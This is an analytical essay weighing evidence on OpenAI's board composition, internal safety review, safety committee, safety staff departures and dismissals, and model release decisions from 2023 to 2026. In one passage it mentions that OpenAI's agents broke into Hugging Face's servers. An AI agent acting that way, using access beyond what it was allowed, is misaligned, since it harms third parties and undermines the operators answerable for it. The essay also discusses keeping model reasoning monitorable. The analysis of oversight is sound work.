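One simple measure of a chief executive's hold on a board is the share of directors who joined after he took office. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call this share co-option:

co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

A chief executive usually has some influence over who joins the board, and directors may feel some allegiance to someone who helped choose them. But the directors who were on the board before he took the job include the people who hired him.

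Coles and colleagues studied about 1,500 large and medium-sized listed American companies between 1996 and 2010. The average co-option was 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.32. At a company with average co-option, a chief executive was considerably more likely to lose the job when the company's shares had done poorly compared with the market. This relationship was almost two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation higher, and it nearly vanished on a fully co-opted board. Chief executives also earned about 7% more for each standard deviation of co-option. The usual measure of a good board, the share of directors who are formally independent of the company, did little to predict any of this.

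This correlation could have other causes. A successful chief executive, for instance, stays for a long time and so accumulates both new directors and job security. Coles and colleagues therefore removed the part of co-option that tenure explains, and compared each company with itself over time. They also used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short appointed new ones, which raised co-option for reasons largely unrelated to the chief executive's performance. The results mostly held up, but other reforms arrived at the same time, and separating their effects required a fairly elaborate statistical model. The measure of dismissal is also crude, because it counts any chief executive who left before 60 as forced out.

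Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, compiled the day after the dismissal, reconstructs the appointments from tax filings and archived web pages. Altman became chief executive in 2019. Of the six directors in office on the morning of 17 November 2023, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley were on the board by the end of 2018, and Toner joined in September 2021. Co-option was therefore 1/6, or 0.17, about one standard deviation below the study's average.

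Co-option had been higher at the start of 2023, when the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd all left between January and July, and nobody replaced them. Hoffman had joined in 2018, before Altman became chief executive, and Hurd had joined in 2021, after he did. Zilis's date is unclear, since OpenAI listed her as a director in a March 2019 blog post but not in its tax filing for that year. Co-option was therefore either 2/9 or 3/9, depending on whether she joined before or after Altman became chief executive. Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed.

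In March 2024 the board grew to seven. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo were already on it, Altman rejoined, and three new directors were added: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that Brockman was rejoining too, but OpenAI's announcement named only Altman as returning. Five of the seven directors had joined since 2019, all except D'Angelo and Altman, who first became a director in 2015, so co-option was 0.71.

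But Altman briefly stopped being chief executive, so his tenure arguably restarted when he came back. On that view Taylor and Summers were not appointed under him, because they arrived in the same deal and, together with D'Angelo, took him back. That leaves only the three directors who joined in March 2024 as co-opted, and the figure falls to 3/7, slightly below the average in the study. The table repeats both calculations for the board of May 2026, as GeekWire listed it. By then Summers and Simo had left, and Zico Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi had joined.

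| Board | Directors | Co-option, counting Altman's tenure from 2019 | Co-option, counting it from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023, before the dismissal | 6 | 1/6 = 0.17 | – |
| March 2024 | 7 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| May 2026 | 8 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

Coles and colleagues also have a version that weights directors by years of service, on the theory that newer directors have less influence in discussions. By that measure, co-option in March 2024 was only about 0.09 if Altman's service restarts at zero, because D'Angelo had served for nearly six years and Taylor and Summers for less than four months. Altman's hold on the board in March 2024 was therefore well above average, about average or very slight, depending on a few defensible choices about how to measure it.

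Evidence about who picked the directors is more useful than any of these figures, and some of it came out at the Musk trial. GeekWire describes an exhibit of text messages from 21 November 2023 in which Altman, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith, discussed more than a dozen possible directors. Scott's verdict on Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, was "strong, strong no", and Nadella testified that he had objected to her and one other candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella suggested Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board four months later. By that evening Altman had proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, who became OpenAI's new board.

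This counts against restarting Altman's tenure. The reason for restarting it is that Taylor and Summers took Altman back, but he had proposed them. They were therefore closer to directors he helped to choose than to directors who chose him, and 0.71 is probably the fairer figure. The messages also show that Altman didn't have a free hand. Smith thought Summers was too risky, and Altman called the arrangement "bullshit" but wanted to accept it to save the company. The board also included D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman four days earlier, so it wasn't picked purely for loyalty.

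The capture hypothesis passes its hoop test because Altman and Microsoft did have a say in choosing the board. But this is weak evidence, since chief executives usually have a say. None of the messages GeekWire quotes is a smoking gun. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He said he had wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing, and that the directors could have ignored his suggestions. Microsoft was clearly protecting its commercial interests, but nothing in the exchange suggests that anyone wanted weaker oversight of risk.

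The rise in co-option was almost inevitable once Altman stayed and three existing directors left, because anyone who filled those seats would have counted as co-opted, even a fierce critic of Altman. The rise is therefore about equally likely under each explanation. Coles and colleagues measured whether boards dismiss chief executives after poor returns, which is a different question from whether they would stop a dangerous model.

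### The WilmerHale review

A company that wants to find its own faults will usually investigate what went wrong, so the quality of OpenAI's inquiry is evidence of whether it was trying to correct itself. On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary OpenAI published three months later, the firm examined the events around the removal of Altman and Brockman, conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It also looked at management and governance problems, both those people had raised with the old board and others it found itself.

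WilmerHale concluded that the old directors' public statement of 17 November had accurately described their decision and their reasons, and that they had expected the dismissal to ease management problems without destabilising the company. It criticised them for rushing and for failing to warn important partners, investigate fully or give Altman a chance to respond. On the main question, it found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

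A dismissal can be justified without being compulsory, so Gerut went too far in taking this to mean that the board should not have fired Altman. As Gerut also noted, the summary omits the cause of the loss of trust, so a reader can't tell whether WilmerHale thought Altman had misled the directors, which was the original accusation.

The special committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman, and the board gave him back his seat on the day it announced the findings. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the deal that brought him back. A finding that Altman should have stayed dismissed would have been very awkward for them, though this does not mean they wanted a particular answer.

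In April 2026 Farrow and Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that WilmerHale had delivered its findings orally and never produced a written report. In a passage Zvi quotes, Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the reporters that doubts about the review might make another one necessary. Zvi, who considers the inquiry mostly fake, also concludes from the article that it concentrated on possible crimes and left out the broader pattern of behaviour. That seems inconsistent with the scope OpenAI described. According to *The Washington Post*, a person WilmerHale interviewed said the firm had offered no way to share information confidentially. If so, employees still working for Altman had a good reason to say little.

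The defence is that the committee didn't need a written report, because it had hired the lawyers to help it make a decision, heard from them several times and then decided. Companies that expect lawsuits also have an ordinary reason to keep sensitive findings off paper, and Musk had first sued OpenAI about a week before the review ended.

This is a fair explanation of why OpenAI published so little, but a less convincing reason for having no document at all, because later directors would need one. Someone who joined the board in 2025 and wanted to know whether to rely on Altman's account of a safety test could not read WilmerHale's findings and would have had to ask colleagues who remembered a briefing. If some directors never got the briefing, they were overseeing Altman without the results of the one inquiry into why their predecessors had stopped trusting him. The absence of a report is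 therefore moderate evidence against self-correction, perhaps close to the invented ratio of 2 above, but it does little to distinguish capture from a reshuffle.

The review is also relevant to the hoop test for self-correction. According to the published summary, WilmerHale mostly found fault with how the old board had dismissed Altman. The summary listed no fault in OpenAI's handling of risk for the company to correct. Some of the reforms announced that day might still help with risk. The clearest example is the anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, given how McCauley had learned of the skipped safety review in India. The others were new governance guidelines, a stricter policy on conflicts of interest and more board committees, all of which a company could adopt under any of the three explanations.

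### What the trial added

Musk's lawsuit came to trial in spring 2026 and did some of what the review had not. Witnesses testified publicly under oath, opposing lawyers could question them, and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts, the jury saw emails, diary entries and text messages. The former directors explained their distrust of Altman, and when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

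Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge then dismissed the case. The jurors did not decide whether Altman had deceived the old board or whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The verdict would have been about equally likely whichever explanation of the crisis is right, so it gives no reason to favor one over another.

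The testimony and documents are much more useful, though the lawyers selected them for a dispute about a charity's money, and nobody at the trial was trying to find out how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe. The judge also stopped lawyers from asking Nadella and Taylor much about how California's and Delaware's attorneys general had been involved in the 2025 restructuring, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The trial therefore revealed a lot about how Altman's overseers were chosen in 2023 and very little about the safeguards the two states later negotiated.

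### The Safety and Security Committee

The most important of those safeguards is a board committee that reviews OpenAI's safety decisions, though it started out weak. OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after dissolving the Superalignment team. The directors on it were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee himself. According to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024), the committee could only make recommendations. It had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and report to the full board, after which OpenAI would publish an update on the recommendations it had adopted.

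In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone as the other members. OpenAI announced that the committee could now, together with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This is slightly better evidence of self-correction than the original committee was, because management gave up a seat and accepted a possible veto. The improvement is small because management loses nothing to a veto until someone uses it, and a chief executive who trusts the other directors can leave the committee without risking much.

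The attorneys general went further in October 2025. Under the terms Delaware published when it allowed the restructuring, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. These powers are real and more specific than any the old board had. They make capture harder, but they are weak evidence of self-correction because OpenAI accepted them in return for permission to restructure.

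The nonprofit's main power over the company is to appoint and remove its directors, and how hard that power is to use depends on who sits on the two boards. According to Courthouse News, Taylor testified in May 2026 that the boards had the same members except for Kolter. So seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, including Altman, would be deciding whether to remove themselves from the company's board. Delaware's terms required the nonprofit to have, by the end of October 2026, a second director who sits only on its board. In May, Kolter was still the only one.

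The best evidence about the committee would be a case in which it and Altman disagreed about a release. The slowdown of August 2026, when OpenAI held back work on a model because it could carry out cyberattacks, might have been one. If Kolter's committee ordered the slowdown against management's wishes, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that oversight worked. If Altman ordered it and the committee agreed, OpenAI was being careful, but the committee's independence remains untested. The minutes of the committee's meetings that month would probably show who ordered it.

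## Safety staff as evidence

Outsiders can't read the committee's minutes, but they often hear when safety staff leave, because many say publicly why they left. After both leaders of the Superalignment team quit in May 2024, an article in Lawfare argued that the best explanation was that OpenAI "is no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". A reply in the newsletter Hyperdimensional objected that the evidence came mostly from people who "had just lost an internal power struggle". Losing such a struggle can bias a witness, but safety staff would also lose one at a company that had stopped listening to them, so the objection doesn't settle much.

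### What staffing can show

The number of safety staff shows roughly how much safety work a company can do, and their share of all staff shows how highly the company ranks that work. Seniority matters because a junior researcher who finds a danger needs someone powerful to act on it. The reporting line matters because a manager who oversees the safety lead and is also responsible for finishing the model has a reason to play down the danger. An observer can also compare the rate at which safety staff leave with the rate for their colleagues. If departures are high across the company, the cause probably has little to do with safety.

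The number of safety staff and their share of the workforce can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company has 30 safety staff among 750 employees, or 4%. Two years later it has 60 among 3,000, or 2%. Safety headcount has doubled while its share has halved, so the company and its critics can each quote a true figure. If most of the new employees sell software, the lower share hardly matters. But if the company now releases twelve models a year instead of three, it has gone from ten safety staff per release to five. The doubling is still a gain for basic research on controlling future AI, because that workload doesn't grow with the number of releases.

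Staff per release may be the most useful of these figures for OpenAI. In July 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). A safety team that stayed the same size would have had less time for each model.

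### The departures of 2024

Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to 16 within months, a loss of 47%. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023, so the same rate across the company would have meant about 360 departures. Journalists would almost certainly have noticed that many, so safety staff very probably left much faster than their colleagues.

The exact percentage is less certain. Kokotajlo had quit in April, four months before he gave the figure, and he decided whom to count. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. The group is so small that counting three more of its members as safety staff who stayed would cut the loss from 47% to 37%.

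It is also unclear how much the November crisis contributed to the departures. Kokotajlo said that the removal of directors who cared about AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal", but that he had considered leaving before the crisis. He described people "individually giving up", without coordination. The crisis may therefore have hastened departures that had an earlier cause.

Counting the safety staff who left OpenAI misses differences in the reasons they gave and where they went. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Jan Leike's complaint that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Leike also said his team had struggled to get computing power. John Schulman, a co-founder who had led alignment work, followed him to Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who advised on OpenAI's readiness for AGI, left in October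 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish. Lilian Weng, the safety lead, left in November and later joined a startup founded by Mira Murati.

OpenAI also lost most of the senior safety staff who had been close to the board. The Safety and Security Committee it created in May 2024 included five employees alongside the directors. Obsolete found that by April 2025, only the head of security and the chief scientist were still in the same or similar jobs. The other three had been the heads of alignment, safety and Preparedness.

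### Who ran Preparedness

The Preparedness team had three heads in less than three years:

| Head | In the post | Next job |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | until July 2024 | AI reasoning research at OpenAI |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | healthcare AI at OpenAI, as a self-described "intern" |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | the implications of AI that improves itself, at OpenAI |

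All three stayed at OpenAI, so a count of resignations would have missed these changes. OpenAI did not announce Mądry's move or Candela's at the time. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person with a safety role "who was empowered at all".

After Candela stepped down, OpenAI spread the work over several teams under an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was to serve for one year. Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025) reported that about nine months later the company was advertising for a head of Preparedness again, at $550,000 a year. It hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, and Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro had the job for about five months. The salary is some evidence that OpenAI took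 the job seriously, though it is small compared with the cost of delaying a model.

Counting the teams OpenAI has closed can overstate how many people it lost. In early 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission, but moved all seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July.

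### The reorganisation of July 2026

When Johannes Heidecke left as head of safety systems, OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took Heidecke's job for the time being and reported to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

Chen said the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is reasonable, because safety researchers who are involved early can change how the company trains a model, while a final check can only approve or delay it. Critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to block a product. Jain would have to persuade Glaese, who is also responsible for research, to hold a model back. But according to TNW, this was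 the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead, so the reporting line may have changed less than it seemed. Gizmodo (2026) found no direct evidence that the company was trimming safety procedures to release products faster.

Commercial executives were leaving in the same weeks. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, the former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, and Altman's deputy, Fidji Simo, who had health problems. The safety staff who left that summer were Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Axios attributed the wider turnover mainly to strategy before a planned stock market listing, and one of its sources described a long-overdue clearing out of weak leaders. This makes the safety exits weaker evidence than those of 2024. To compare safety and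 commercial departures properly, an observer would need to know how many senior people each group had to begin with.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Balesni was also negotiating with other companies about keeping models "monitorable", meaning that people can still read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The third, Jasmine Wang, co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

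OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026).

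The researchers answered on 8 October in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking a story about new, less monitorable model designs to *The Information*, and said the story had harmed their own work. They also gave their side of each case:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
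- Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to end this access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

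Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a rule about confidential information while doing their job in good faith. OpenAI's silence about the details is weak evidence, because employers rarely publish their case against former staff, however strong it is. The researchers have an obvious interest in their own version, but they made claims that records could disprove. For instance, the IT department should have a record of Wang's request. It would also help to know whether OpenAI dismisses commercial staff for similar breaches.

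An earlier dismissal led to a similar dispute. In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Two disputed cases in a year are more worrying than one, but outsiders know too little about either to treat them as a pattern.

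The letter's main complaint was about how the dismissals affected the people still at OpenAI. If someone could be fired in October for conduct that was normal in September, the researchers argued, then nobody knew what was allowed, and staff would stop raising concerns and talking to outside experts. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. The researchers asked the company to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. Outsiders can check whether METR keeps its access, but they can't easily tell whether ordinary employees have become more afraid to speak.

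### Resigning and staying

David Robinson's resignation became public in the same week as the dismissals, though nobody has reported a connection. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He called the industry's measures of whether AI systems share human values "coarse", which matters because outsiders rely on the reports he led.

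In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures grow as models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him saying that he never met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He considered staying to fight for change, but said he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to think about it. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

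Robinson's account is more useful than his departure alone because readers can check some of it. They could use the published careers of OpenAI's safety staff to count how many came from aviation, nuclear power or a similar field. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, which shows that he wanted attention but doesn't affect that count.

A few weeks earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His case fits poorly with a simple story in which careful people leave OpenAI for a safer competitor, as Leike and Schulman had done in 2024.

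Many of Coxon's colleagues stayed, and some of them are worried too. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% while judging current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Another Anthropic researcher told *The New Yorker* that he often wonders whether "maybe we should just stop", as Tech Brew (2026) noted. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition. People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether they do more good inside a company or outside it, so Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's decision to stay are poor evidence of who thinks the danger is greater.

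### From departures to danger

People also leave AI companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Competitors offer a lot of money, and at least seven OpenAI researchers went to Meta in 2025, according to TNW. Others leave because they are ill or exhausted. Exhaustion is only partly unrelated to safety, because tired safety staff at a company that keeps shortening its release cycles may be more likely to miss something.

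If the most worried people leave, the staff who remain will seem calmer even though nothing has improved. Suppose five people on a team of ten think the company is reckless. If four of them resign, the proportion who think so falls from 50% to 17% (one of six) without anyone changing their mind. If the most employable people leave instead, their departures mainly reflect demand for their skills. A researcher with three job offers may quit over a small grievance, while an equally unhappy colleague with a mortgage and no offers stays.

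It therefore helps to look at what people gave up by leaving. A move to a better-paid job at a competitor is little evidence about safety. Researchers provide more when they give up money and influence to say something specific, though they can still be wrong.

Departures after 8 October 2026 are harder to interpret, because on that day Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Suppose that, before his appeal, a safety researcher had a 40% chance of quitting a careless company within a year and a 10% chance of quitting a careful one. A resignation was then four times as likely at the careless company. If the appeal adds 20 percentage points to both, the chances become 60% and 30%, and a resignation is only twice as likely at the careless company. These numbers are invented, but any appeal that also persuades people to leave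 careful companies will make resignations weaker evidence of carelessness. Coxon, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers had all left before Bengio's appeal was published.

His appeal could also make a company less careful, if the employees most likely to object to a risky release follow his advice and leave. Bengio could reply that they had too little influence to make much difference, and Robinson's experience gives that some support.

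Silence among the remaining staff is at least as ambiguous, because they may be content or afraid. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The dismissals of October 2026 gave current staff a new reason to be cautious. Some employees may also know too little to object. One former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so closely held that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

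### Cleaning house or jumping ship

Researchers who study corporate fraud face a similar problem, because outside directors often leave a company after a fraud comes to light. The board may be pushing them out to win back the trust of investors and customers, or the directors may be leaving to protect their own reputations. *Cleaning house or jumping ship?* (Marcel and Cowen, 2014) compares how much each motive mattered, using director departures after 63 financial frauds.

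Directors have reputations to protect. In a companion study, Cowen and Marcel studied directors of 63 companies that had been forced to admit overstating their finances. On average, these directors were dismissed from 28% of their other board seats, according to The Psychologist. Safety researchers may face the opposite incentive, since OpenAI's former staff have had little trouble finding work and a public resignation can bring them attention.

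The basic comparison would still work at an AI company. If the company is replacing staff to correct its failures, the people responsible for a failure should leave, while those who warned about it should stay and gain authority. Korbak and Balesni had been investigating the Hugging Face breach, so their dismissal doesn't look like this kind of correction unless they broke the rules, as OpenAI says they did. If staff are leaving because they think the company is failing, those with the best prospects elsewhere should leave first. An outsider could estimate those prospects from publications and later jobs, but would need inside information to find out who had given warnings.

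Other studies of directors suggest further tests:

- Pozner (2007), in *An Exploration of the Social Mechanisms Driving the Consequences of Earnings Restatements*, found that more outside directors left where boards were more independent, and took this as a sign that they left voluntarily. Her sample came from an index of 1,500 American companies. With only a handful of frontier AI companies, nobody could repeat this test.
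- According to Delve's *Higher turnover among boards of directors is linked to corporate fraud*, directors were more likely to resign when the fraud was more serious. An observer could check whether safety staff leave more often after serious incidents than after minor ones, once the dates on which staff learned of them are known.
- Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, compared directors who resigned publicly with those who left quietly, and found that the quiet ones were typically retired people in their mid-sixties. Someone could sort OpenAI's leavers in the same way, to see whether those who speak out differ in age, wealth or seniority from those who don't.

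But these researchers already knew that the companies had misstated their accounts, and they studied the departures that followed. OpenAI's critics start from the departures and infer a fault that nobody has established. To support that inference, they need to know how often safety staff leave a company that is handling risk well. Frontier companies could supply part of the answer by publishing each quarter how many safety researchers and how many other researchers joined, left or changed teams.

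## Release decisions as evidence

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI called off the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before it was due. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during testing and that Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Critics of the July reorganisation had worried about Jain's position under a research executive.

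Delaying a model's release can be better evidence than a statement of good intentions because the company has already paid to train the model, may lose customers to a competitor, and gives other companies time to catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company would hold back a model after worrying test results 60% of the time and a careless one 15% of the time. A delay is then four times as likely at the careful company. A statement that safety is a priority is about equally likely to come from either, so it does little to distinguish them.

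Delaying a model's release is informative only if the company did it for safety. Companies also postpone models because the models are unreliable, or because the companies lack the computing power to serve millions of users.

### What an outsider could count

Three measures would cover most of what matters in a release:

- **Testing days:** the number of days between giving testers a nearly final version and releasing the model. Companies seldom publish both dates, so most of what outsiders know comes from testers who talk to journalists. A day is also not a fixed amount of work, since an automated test can finish overnight.
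- **Same-day safety reports:** the share of major releases for which the company publishes a system card on the first day. The dates are public, but people can disagree about which releases are major.
- **Withheld releases:** the number of models a company delays, cancels or restricts to fewer users or features on safety grounds. Outsiders can count only the cases that companies announce or staff leak.

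The count of withheld releases is also hard to interpret, because companies don't publish how many models did badly in testing. A company that withheld two models would look the same whether two or ten had failed its tests. A company with no delays might have safe models or might ignore its test results.

### Skipped reviews before the crisis

Before November 2023, OpenAI had an internal safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Murati testified by video at the Musk trial in May 2026 that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass this board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...*.

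Harrison Dupré doesn't name the model or say whether the board eventually reviewed it. The testimony is therefore evidence that Altman was willing to go around a safeguard, but not that a dangerous model reached the public. The article includes no reply from OpenAI. At the trial, Altman said in general terms that he was honest and that there had been misunderstandings. There could have been one here if a lawyer had told him something narrower, such as that no law required the review. Murati risked prosecution if she lied, though she now runs a competing company. Messages between Altman and the lawyers would be better evidence than his memory or Murati's.

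Microsoft's early release of a model in India is a second example of a skipped review. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told *The New Yorker* that the review "just was kind of completely ignored". Zvi identifies the model as an early GPT-4 and thinks the episode had lasting effects, because material about the chatbot's "Sydney" persona got into later training data. According to Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’*, the magazine's investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal memos and messages, so it doesn't depend on one unhappy employee's account.

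The *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025) reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Judged by length of testing, OpenAI did well with GPT-4, despite what happened in India. Before the crisis, OpenAI seems to have tested patiently but enforced its rules badly, so a skipped review after the crisis would not by itself show that things had got worse.

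### Shorter tests and late reports

Testing time seems to have fallen after the crisis. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but conceded that the launch had been stressful. A year later, Criddle reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

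That defence is reasonable for tests that use the same thousand questions for every model, but weaker for tests meant to find abilities nobody thought to ask about. One person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

The record on system cards is more mixed. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card 87 days after launch, and took 23 days for deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web searches. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. But o1-preview, o3-mini, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 all had system cards on launch day. That is five of these eight launches between May 2024 and August 2025, or 63%. The figure rises to five of six, or 83%, if deep research is excluded as a product built on another model and GPT-4.1 is excluded for the reason OpenAI gave.

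Little evidence is available for comparison. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 on the day of its release but none for GPT-4 Turbo, which it previewed eleven days before Altman's dismissal, so missing reports began under the old board. Google was late too, publishing the equivalent document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. Competition explains the late reports at least as well as the change in OpenAI's directors does, and it probably explains the shorter tests better.

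The pressure on testing time hadn't eased by 2026. That July, Chen told staff that release cycles had "come down greatly". Shorter cycles leave less room for a test that takes two months to find something, though they don't show that OpenAI tested each model for fewer days, because teams can test one model while training another.

### When the government decides

In June 2026 the US government made some release decisions itself. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare (October 2026) recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top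 models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

A count of withheld releases for 2026 would include these three models, but they are very little evidence of self-correction, because a careless company has to obey an export order just as a careful one does. If the withdrawal made the public safer for 19 days, the Commerce Department deserves the credit. Anthropic's standards may not have changed between 11 June and 2 July.

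The GPT-5.6 case is less clear-cut because a company can refuse a request, although refusing is harder when the same government is also giving orders. It would help to know whether OpenAI kept any of the limits after officials stopped asking for them, since keeping them would have been its own choice.

These events also make later, voluntary delays harder to interpret because a company that expects an order may prefer to act first. OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Beaumont describes new pressure on the industry to answer for how people could abuse its models. OpenAI therefore had something to gain from acting on the safety concerns in public, though that doesn't make them false.

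### OpenAI slows down

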